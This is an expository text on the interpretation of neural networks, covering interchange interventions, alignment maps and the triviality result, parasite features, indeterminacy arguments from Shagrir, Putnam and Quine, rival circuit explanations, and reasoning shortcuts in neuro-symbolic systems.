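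$$h^1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad h^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h^1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_3h^2)$$

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}D&0\\0&D\end{pmatrix} \ \text{ with } \ D = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&-0.99&-0.99\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of a matrix holds the weights into one neuron. In $W_1$, each 0 stands for a two-by-two block of zeros.

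Let every input be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer contains $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_4$ and $x_4 - x_3$, with negative values replaced by 0. If $x_1 = x_2$, the first two neurons are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. These two neurons therefore form the group for $B_1$, which is 1 when their values are equal. The other two neurons form the group for $B_2$ in the same way.

Let $d_1$ be the sum of the first two neurons and $d_2$ the sum of the other two, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The second hidden layer computes $d_1 - d_2$, $d_2 - d_1$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, again with 0 for negatives, and the output is

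$$y = \max\big(0,\ |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2)\big).$$

The answer is "alike" when $y = 0$. Now take the base (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair differs and whose second pair matches, and the source (0, 0, 1, 0), in which it is the other way round. To transfer $B_1$, hold the first two hidden neurons at the values they had for the source:

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | $y$ | Answer |
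|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | not alike |
| Source | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | not alike |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | alike |

In the algorithm, $B_1$ changes to 1 while $B_2$ stays at 1, so $C$ becomes 1 and the answer is also "alike". Neither input gives that answer by itself, so it cannot have simply been carried over from the source. Every other interchange of $B_1$, $B_2$ or both also matches, because the output depends only on $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the network gives the right answer for all four combinations.

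In logical terms, the algorithm evaluates $(A_1 \leftrightarrow A_2) \leftrightarrow (A_3 \leftrightarrow A_4)$. The network's outputs show only that it computes this formula or an equivalent one. The interventions give evidence that particular groups of hidden neurons encode the truth values of $A_1 \leftrightarrow A_2$ and $A_3 \leftrightarrow A_4$.

### Translation before grouping

That network is easy to read because its designers gave each variable its own neurons. Training usually spreads information over many neurons, with each neuron contributing to several variables. Suppose two neurons store the bits $b_1$ and $b_2$ as

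$$n_1 = b_1 - b_2, \qquad n_2 = b_1 + b_2.$$

The base has bits (1, 0) and activations (1, 1). The source has bits (0, 1) and activations (−1, 1). Transferring $b_1$ from source to base should give bits (0, 0) and activations (0, 0). But transferring $n_1$ gives activations (−1, 1), which changes both bits, and transferring $n_2$ changes nothing, so no grouping of the neurons isolates $b_1$.

If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and rescale them, the new coordinates are $(n_1 + n_2)/2 = b_1$ and $(n_2 - n_1)/2 = b_2$. Replacing the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation and rescaling gives (0, 0), as required. The function that computes the new coordinates is called an alignment map, written $\phi$. It must be invertible so that every change in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one change in the activations. To intervene through $\phi$, we compute $\phi$ for the base and the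 source, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to the result.

Geiger and colleagues report that this step was necessary for a network that had learned the same-or-different task. A search in 2024 found no suitable groups of neurons in the network, but found the algorithm's variables after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. The search method, distributed alignment search, adjusts $\phi$ gradually until the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's.

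Other translations are harder to accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which $D_1$ registers whether the first pair matches, $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. No single part of the circuit registers whether the second pair matches. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so an invertible translation can define $B_2$ as $[D_1 = D_2]$. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm. But to set $B_1$ to "different", the experimenter has to set $D_1$ to "different" and rewire $D_2$ to turn on exactly when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm, and whether they are right depends on which translations we allow.

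### Any algorithm, any network

If we allow every invertible alignment map, the intervention test becomes trivial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that meets five assumptions:

| Assumption | When it holds |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable. | True of text and digital images. |
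| Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer. | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. Other networks may lose information. |
| From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output. | May fail in theory for large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice. |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer. | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms. |
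| The network solves the task. | Has to be checked for each network. |

The idea of the proof is clearest for one hidden layer with two neurons and an algorithm with one variable, $V$. We number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since each input has its own hidden state, we can choose an alignment map that gives the hidden state for input $k$ the coordinates $(k, k)$. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can compute $V$ from the first coordinate alone, and we let that coordinate stand for $V$.

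An interchange with base $b$ and source $s$ produces the coordinates $(s, b)$. If $s$ and $b$ are different inputs, the network never reaches these coordinates by itself, so we are free to map them to activations that lead the network to the output the algorithm gives for input $b$ with $V$ taken from $s$. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because networks are continuous functions, there are uncountably many for each output, while there are only countably many pairs $(s, b)$. Each pair can therefore have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible. If $s$ and $b$ are the same input, the interchange changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary output, so the network must solve the task for that output to be correct. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

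The alignment map already contains the algorithm's answers, much as the unrestricted encoding map contained the addition table for the network that copies its input. The second assumption also makes every hidden layer an input memory in Chalmers's sense. The construction can fail when that assumption doesn't hold. For example, the network that computes "A or B, but not both" from $A \vee B$ and $A \wedge B$ has the same hidden state for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no alignment map can recover $A \wedge \neg B$ from it.

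### What alignment maps find in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for suitable groups of them. The linear map can rotate or reflect the activations. The non-linear map is itself an invertible neural network. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

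Their first experiments used the same-or-different task, with four numbers describing each object and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Without interventions, the trained network answered more than 99% of cases correctly. For the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$, the identity map generally did worst. The linear map's accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. This drop, also seen in the earlier work on this task, suggested that the variables were easier to find in the early layers. But the non-linear map was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map.

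For one algorithm, every map gave an accuracy near 50%, which is about what guessing would give. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and computes the rest in a single step. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 interventions, it fitted more than 99% of them. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it fitted no more than 55% of them. They suspect that the map was too small to express the complicated function the theorem describes.

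They then tried untrained networks with random weights. On the same-or-different task, the most complex non-linear map reached more than 80% accuracy for the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. The theorem does not predict this, because it assumes the network solves the task.

The results for language models were more extreme. These experiments used four sizes of Pythia, a family of models available at many stages of training, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, untrained models of all four sizes reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The score counts only outputs after an intervention,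 so a network can score 100% even if it fails the task without one.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, which cannot store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and as the model trained, their accuracy roughly followed its performance on the task.

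This remedy assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of the state space, such as lines and planes. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear search will miss it. Geiger and colleagues list linear findings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and several other tasks. These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers looked only for linear structure. Sutter and colleagues question whether a method that assumes the hypothesis can test it.

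Some networks encode variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues in 2024, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are a milder problem because a linear map can still isolate the few dimensions that contain the whole shape. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in a non-linear form.

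Even if the hypothesis is true, linear maps can give false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose this neuron, $g$, is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and another neuron, $n$, makes the verb singular when $n$ is negative and plural when $n$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is negative for each, say −1.

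Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to $g + n$ and the other to $n - g$. Transfer the first coordinate from "woman" to "man":

| | $g$ | $n$ | $g + n$ | $n - g$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| Source: "woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| Base with $g + n$ from the source | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The rotation has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output, so the intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. They also found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score under a linear map is therefore not enough to show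 that the network uses the variable.

### Weighing complexity against accuracy

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but give less credit to complicated ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect alignment both before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. As it learned, a simpler map was enough, as we would expect if the network was starting to do computation that the map previously had to do.

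This assumes that the map's size measures how much of the computation the map does itself, and that someone can decide how much accuracy justifies an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues (2025) see no principled way to decide this. Researchers had the same dispute over probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, because a powerful probe may memorise the property instead of finding it. They proposed control tasks and measures of complexity but never settled the question. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

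### Requiring the map to generalise

The map in the triviality proof contains a separate answer for every pair of inputs, so learning some of the answers doesn't help with the rest. That suggests testing a trained map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the original Pythia experiment, the training and test sentences were different but shared some names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they found no successful alignment for the untrained model, even with a non-linear map. For the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

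Geiger and colleagues also rely on generalisation, but they use it to judge explanations rather than to define implementation. They accept the triviality theorem and its consequence that, with unrestricted translations, a network implements every algorithm for a task it solves. At least in principle, the translation gives an experimenter real control over the network and lets them change one variable while leaving the others alone. They think we could hardly ask for more if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network.

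We usually also want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we explain this by the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. We should expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. The prediction will succeed only if the child's own processing puts "same direction" into whatever state stood for "same expression", and an artificial translation gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. One of their examples is to ask whether a price lies between two numbers, but to give the price in Turkish lira.

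On this view, whether an explanation is good depends partly on which new inputs matter to us. The hand-built network for the same-or-different task works for inputs of 0 and 1, but it can fail on other numbers. If one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1, then $y = 199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01$ and the network outputs "not alike". This failure matters if we claim that the network has a general notion of "same", but not if we are interested only in binary inputs.

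Testing generalisation also fails to rule out every parasite feature. In the imagined language model, the extra neuron registers the gender of new nouns as reliably as that of old ones, so the false link between gender and verb number would also hold in new sentences. Changing that neuron alone is a more direct test, and it exposes the false link because the verb never changes. In a trained model, the direction that distinguishes gender may have other effects on the output, which makes the result harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues require the two directions in a parasite feature to be causally independent, but acknowledge in their 2026 paper that independence is hard to define inside a deep network. Chalmers's reply to Putnam had the same problem.

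## Looking for rival interpretations that pass the same tests

Interpretation is indeterminate when several mappings pass all the stated tests. This can happen even when the tests include strict rules for the mapping and every intervention. For example, the network that always settles on (1, 1) still had two possible theories when each neuron was mapped to an atom and all neurons shared one polarity. Interpreters can disagree about which activations to group together, which truth value each group stands for, what the names refer to, and which neurons carry out which step. Settling one of these questions may leave the others open.

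### Where to draw the line between high and low

In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) imagines a nerve cell with two inputs. The first carries 50 to 100 millivolts when something brown is in view, and the second carries the same voltage when a cow is in view. The cell emits 50 to 100 millivolts exactly when both inputs are in that range. If 1 stands for anything above 50 millivolts and 0 for anything below, the cell computes AND, and an output of 1 means a brown cow.

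Now suppose we measure the cell more finely. Call voltages below 25 millivolts low, those from 25 to 50 middle, and those above 50 high. The cell turns out to emit a high voltage when both inputs are high, a low voltage when both are low, and a middle voltage in every other case:

| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First input low** | low | middle | middle |
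| **First input middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **First input high** | middle | middle | high |

If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the cell computes AND. If middle counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same cell computes OR. Both descriptions are correct for all nine combinations, whether or not they ever occur. Chalmers's requirement that a mapping hold under other conditions therefore doesn't decide between them.

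An artificial neuron can behave in a similar way. Hold inputs A and B at any values from 0 to 1, and let C be their average. The theory that the network encodes depends on which activations count as true:

| Activations that count as true | Theory encoded |
|---|---|
| only 1 | $C \leftrightarrow (A \wedge B)$ |
| 0.5 and above | $((A \wedge B) \to C) \wedge (C \to (A \vee B))$ |
| anything above 0 | $C \leftrightarrow (A \vee B)$ |

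With the threshold at 0.5, C is true if both inputs are true and false if neither is, but it can be true or false if only one is. For example, inputs of 1 and 0.2 average 0.6, which makes C true, while 0.6 and 0.2 average 0.4, which makes it false. Anyone who claims that a network encodes an AND rule should therefore check whether the rule still holds at other thresholds.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call this functional indeterminacy, because different groupings give the system different functional structures. They report that some philosophers would take the most basic grouping as the real computational structure, which for Shagrir's cell would be the table with three levels. This gives a single answer, but the three-level table is neither AND nor OR, so it leaves open which two-valued theory the cell encodes.

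### Swapping true and false

Once the groups are fixed, we still have to decide what they stand for. In the four-neuron network, swapping true and false turned OR into AND. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity interpretative indeterminacy.

Swapping true and false throughout turns a function $f(A, B)$ into its dual, $\neg f(\neg A, \neg B)$. AND and OR are duals of each other, but the dual of XOR ("exactly one is true") is "both are the same", so the swap cannot turn XOR into OR. It leaves some functions unchanged, such as NOT and a majority vote among three inputs.

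Labels for numbers can be just as flexible. A machine that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 becomes a multiplier if we read each number $x$ as $2^x$, since $4 \times 8 = 32$. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that a slide rule works this way, because it adds lengths but has logarithmic markings that let the user read off a product.

Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives a later example, in which one gate is connected to an arm in two ways. In the first setup, high voltages mean that something is pressing on the left or right side of the arm's gripping surface, and a high output means pressure on at least one side. We would explain the arm's movement by saying the gate computes OR. In the second, low voltages mean pressure, and a low output means pressure on both sides, so AND is the better explanation. The gate is the same in both setups, so Shagrir concludes that something outside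 it must determine which function it computes.

Engineers usually supply that outside fact for a trained network's inputs and outputs when they label the data. If the training set uses 1 for "pedestrian present", an output of 1 has an agreed reading, but the hidden neurons have no agreed reading.

### What the names refer to

AND and OR differ in truth value for some inputs. In first-order logic, two interpretations can agree on the truth value of every sentence and still be about different things. Suppose the domain consists of Ann, her son Bob, and Bob's son Cal, and shift every reference along by one person:

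| Expression | Usual reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | Cal |
| "Cal" | Cal | Ann |
| "is a parent of" | holds from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Cal | holds from Bob to Cal and from Cal to Ann |

"Ann is a parent of Bob" is true under both interpretations. Under the shifted one, it means that Bob stands in the shifted relation to Cal, which is true. All other sentences keep their truth values too, because the same shift applies to both the names and the relation.

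The same works for any permutation $\pi$ of a domain. If $\pi M$ is the interpretation we get by moving all the references in $M$ along $\pi$, then for every sentence $S$,

$$M \vDash S \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \pi M \vDash S.$$

Now take a network that semantically encodes $L$ under a map $i$, and replace each interpretation $M$ in $i(x)$ with $\pi M$. After aggregation, exactly the same sentences are true throughout $\mathcal{M}_N$, so the network still encodes $L$. The definition of a semantic encoding can therefore tell us which theory a network encodes without telling us what that theory is about. (In the four-object network, swapping the patterns for $a$ and $d$ did change the theory, because it moved the names but not the predicates.)

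W. V. Quine used replacements like these to argue that how people use whole sentences does not determine what their words refer to. In one of his examples, each term for a physical object refers instead to the rest of the universe, and the predicates change meaning to compensate.

Hilary Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) uses model theory to make a broader argument. It considers an ideal theory that is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone could make. If the world contains infinitely many things, we can assign the theory's words referents that make the theory true of the world and keep the observations correct. Putnam challenged realists who believe that even an ideal theory could be false to explain what makes this assignment wrong.

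David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that a correct interpretation favours the natural ones. For example, being an electron is more natural than being an electron or a teacup, because things that share the first property really resemble each other. The shifted relation in the family example looks unnatural in this sense, because it holds both between a father and his son and between a grandson and his grandmother.

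Putnam could answer proposals of this kind with the argument he had used against the idea that causes fix reference. "Words refer to natural properties" is one more sentence, and a suitable reinterpretation of "refer" and "natural" makes it true under the shifted interpretation too. The proposal would then be just more theory in need of interpretation. Lewis objected that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make the sentence about the constraint true.

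Lewis's point is convincing for encoding maps. A researcher can check whether a map uses the same threshold for every neuron, even if the network doesn't represent the word "threshold". If Putnam's argument applies to the researcher's own words, it applies to all of science, so it gives no special reason to doubt claims about networks. The harder problem is deciding which maps are natural. Newman's objection already raised this problem, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave it open.

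### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when everyone agrees on what the inputs and outputs mean, claims about the steps in between can have rivals. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find a simple algorithm inside a trained network and show where the network carries it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards single out one explanation, using networks small enough that they could list the candidates.

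Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the correct answer for every input when the rest is removed. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, requiring each neuron's reading to be consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. The circuits had about 536 readings each on average, or 45,543 in total, not counting alternatives that only swap 0 and 1.

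Some rival interpretations arise because we can group activations into truth values in different ways. A neuron that adds two binary inputs, A and B, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as true, it computes OR, and if we count only 2 as true, it computes AND. Later neurons rule out some of these groupings, but not all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its variables, then testing the candidates with interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 perfect mappings, not counting narrower versions of the same mapping.

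These 159 mappings are stronger evidence of indeterminacy than the 45,543 circuit readings, because they passed an intervention test. But Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. If a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, both locations are correct, so some of the 159 may not be real rivals. Two different algorithms that both fit perfectly are stronger evidence than two locations for the same one.

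The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

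The first network computes XOR under every explanation of it, so we can safely say that its output neuron encodes "exactly one of A and B." The claim that a certain hidden neuron encodes $A \vee B$ remains uncertain until someone has looked for alternative interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique. Another option is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They are more hopeful about a stricter use of causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. This would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, since a part that can do the job alone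 need not be the part that does it in the full network. They also recommend checking each explanation against many criteria at once, and concede that uniqueness may be out of reach. Physics has a similar case in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

### Networks that learn the wrong concepts

In some systems, engineers fix the theory and train a neural network to map inputs, such as photographs, to concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". The theory's rules then turn these concepts into a label, such as "stop". The training data contain the correct labels but not the correct concepts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network learns the wrong concepts but the system still produces the right labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues,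 2023) gave an early systematic analysis of the problem.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will still stop whenever it should. Even training on every combination of pedestrians and lights will not correct this, because the correct and the confused network give the same label every time. D'Avila Garcez and Odense describe such cases as interpretations that satisfy the knowledge base but are not the ones the engineers wanted.

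With binary digits, we can list every possibility. Suppose a single classifier looks at images of a handwritten 0 or 1, one at a time, and assigns each the concept 0 or 1. If it treats all images of the same digit alike, there are four possible mappings. A fixed rule then combines the concepts for two images into a label:

| Mapping | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Label is XOR | Label is AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
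| Correct | 0 | 1 | always right | always right |
| Flipped | 1 | 0 | always right | wrong for (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 0) | wrong for (1, 1) |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 0) | wrong for all but (1, 1) |

Two mappings fit the XOR labels perfectly, but only one fits the AND labels. Training on the XOR labels does not reliably find the correct mapping. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits in which all 20 training runs learned to predict the XOR labels, but 11 learned the flipped digits.

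The count also depends on the network's architecture. Suppose the network sees both images together and can assign any pair of concepts to any pair of digits. There are now $4^4 = 256$ mappings. For XOR, two pairs of digits have the label 0 and two have the label 1, and a mapping fits if it sends each pair to one with the same label. Each of the four pairs has two acceptable destinations, so

$$2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$$

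mappings fit, as Marconato and colleagues calculate. For AND, three pairs have the label 0 and one has the label 1, so $3^3 \times 1^1 = 27$ mappings fit. AND determines the concepts completely when both images go through the same classifier, but it leaves more freedom than XOR when the network can treat each pair as a whole. In general, if $M$ combinations of concepts share a label, that label multiplies the number of fitting mappings by $M^M$.

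Gaps in the training data also allow rival interpretations. Suppose a network learns to add digits from only two examples, $4 + 5 = 9$ and $3 + 2 = 5$. A classifier that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right.

The problem gets worse if the network also has to learn the rule. With AND labels, it could flip both digits and learn the rule "neither concept is 1", which gives the right label for every pair. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to such systems. Its simulations indicate that these joint shortcuts are very common. They also indicate that contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples, helps partly, and that the other remedies tested do not help.

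### Symmetries of the rules

Flipping both digits leaves every XOR label unchanged, so the flip is a symmetry of the rule. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries like this one. They treat the rules as constraints on the mapping and ask whether the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies them.

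Checking only swaps between two concepts can miss rival interpretations. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three network outputs, $n_0$, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and three concepts, 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the concept for $n_1$ to come one step after the concept for $n_0$, and the concept for $n_2$ one step after that, where 0 follows 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two concepts breaks a rule, but rotating all three gives (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which both satisfy the rules.

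The absence of symmetries also doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If the AND of two digits is labelled 0, the digits could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). No flip is a symmetry here, because flipping the first digit, the second or both turns one of these pairs into (1, 1), which has the label 1.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, proves that in the binary case, symmetries account for all the alternatives exactly when the solutions form an affine coset. This means that a set of flips, closed under combination, takes one solution to all the others and never to a non-solution. The pairs with XOR label 1 meet this condition, because flipping both digits turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and back. The three pairs with AND label 0 cannot meet it, because the number of members in an affine coset is always a power of two.

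The result also depends on which relabellings we consider. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as one relabelling applied to every output, which makes little sense if some outputs are colours and others are shapes. Xu analyses a benchmark in which two objects have to match in colour, shape and material. There are two colours, three shapes and two materials, so there are 12 solutions. If each attribute can have its own relabelling, symmetries connect all 12. If we instead number the values of each attribute and apply one relabelling to all the numbers, 60 of the 66 pairs of solutions appear unrelated. The shared relabelling also leaves one shape fixed, and which one depends on the order in which a configuration file lists the shapes.

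Symmetries and other ambiguities show where shortcuts are possible, but training determines which ones appear. Xu trained networks to recognise digits from the results of arithmetic, and all 94 shortcuts occurred in one case, a product of 0, which shows only that at least one digit is 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had the role of 0, the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead. Twelve other cases also allowed an ambiguity that the network could have learned, but none produced a shortcut.

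### When a rival does no harm

Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts don't matter if we want only accurate labels that obey the rules. More generally, an ambiguity is harmless for a question if all the rival interpretations give it the same answer. There are 16 yes-or-no questions about a pair of binary digits, one for each way of assigning answers to the four pairs. If we don't know whether a classifier has flipped the digits, we can trust its answers to only four: "are they different?", "are they the same?", and the two trivial questions whose answer is always yes or always no. For "are both digits 1?", the flipped classifier gives the wrong answer for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

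The answer can therefore change when someone uses the same concepts for a new purpose. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights is safe under the rule it was trained on, which treats the two alike. Marconato and colleagues imagine giving its concepts to an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The new rule distinguishes pedestrians from lights, so the ambulance might drive on with people in the road. The car's explanations are wrong even under the original rule, because it would report a red light after stopping for a pedestrian.

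Combining networks can also cause errors. Suppose two classifiers have each learned XOR, but only one of them reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. Each gives perfect answers when it reads both images. If one reads the first image and the other reads the second, every XOR answer is wrong.

A few labelled examples can often identify the intended concepts. For the flipped digits, one image labelled "0" is enough. Takemura and colleagues describe an example with four outputs and eight acceptable mappings, where two well-chosen labels identify the right mapping. They also prove that deciding whether rules have a unique solution is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A solver can still search for a second solution before training, and if it finds one, the engineers know which concepts to label.

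## Does the network hold the axioms or only their consequences?

Let $A$ stand for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and $B$ for "the Eiffel Tower is in France". The knowledge bases $\{A,\ A \to B\}$ and $\{A,\ B\}$ have the same single model, so a network that semantically encodes one also encodes the other. We therefore cannot use Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition to determine which axioms the network holds.

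The choice of axioms matters when one of them is revised. If we replace $A$ with $\neg A$, the first knowledge base becomes $\{\neg A,\ A \to B\}$, which leaves open whether the tower is in France. The second becomes $\{\neg A,\ B\}$, which still entails that it is.

Two small networks differ in the same way. In both, neuron A has a bias of 1 and no inputs, so it is always on after one update. In the chained network, B has a bias of −1 and a connection of weight 1 from A, so B copies A. In the unchained network, B has a bias of 1 and no inputs. Both networks settle in (1, 1) from every starting state, and they come apart only when someone holds A at 0:

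| Network | Settled state (A, B) | Settled state with A held at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Unchained | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

(A binary neuron has no third value, so B becomes false in the chained network, where the logic would leave it open.)

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine drew a similar distinction for grammar in 1970. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps to cause the behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it. Danish schoolchildren who learn English from a grammar book can be guided by its rules in this sense, while most native speakers' behaviour only fits them. Noam Chomsky and his followers took an intermediate position, that rules guide native speakers who cannot state them. Quine worried that different sets of rules can pick out exactly the same sentences, so if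 a speaker can state none of them, it is unclear what makes one set the speaker's own.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) notes that a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would separate the two. If two rules agree on every input, however, we have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses. The chained network has a connection that makes B depend on A, and the unchained network has none, although neither can state a rule. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for the chained network's condition, which lies between merely fitting a rule and being able to state it. Budding takes the term from Martin Davies, who developed it in response to worries like Quine's.

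### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans had proposed in 1981 that we can find a speaker's axioms by watching how the ability to understand sentences comes and goes. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates, whose only sentences are the 100 that join a name to a predicate. Wright compares a theory with one axiom per sentence to a theory with one axiom per word and a rule of combination. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about the debate, adds a version that builds the rule into each predicate:

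| Theory | Number of axioms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasebook | 100 | "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. |
| Dictionary | 21 | "a" denotes John. An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. A sentence is true if and only if what its name denotes satisfies its predicate. |
| Templates | 20 | "a" denotes John. A sentence with "F" is true if and only if what its name denotes is bald. |

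These theories are not strictly equivalent, since only the dictionary and the templates entail that "a" denotes John. But they agree on the meaning of each of the 100 sentences, so they make the same predictions about what a competent speaker will understand.

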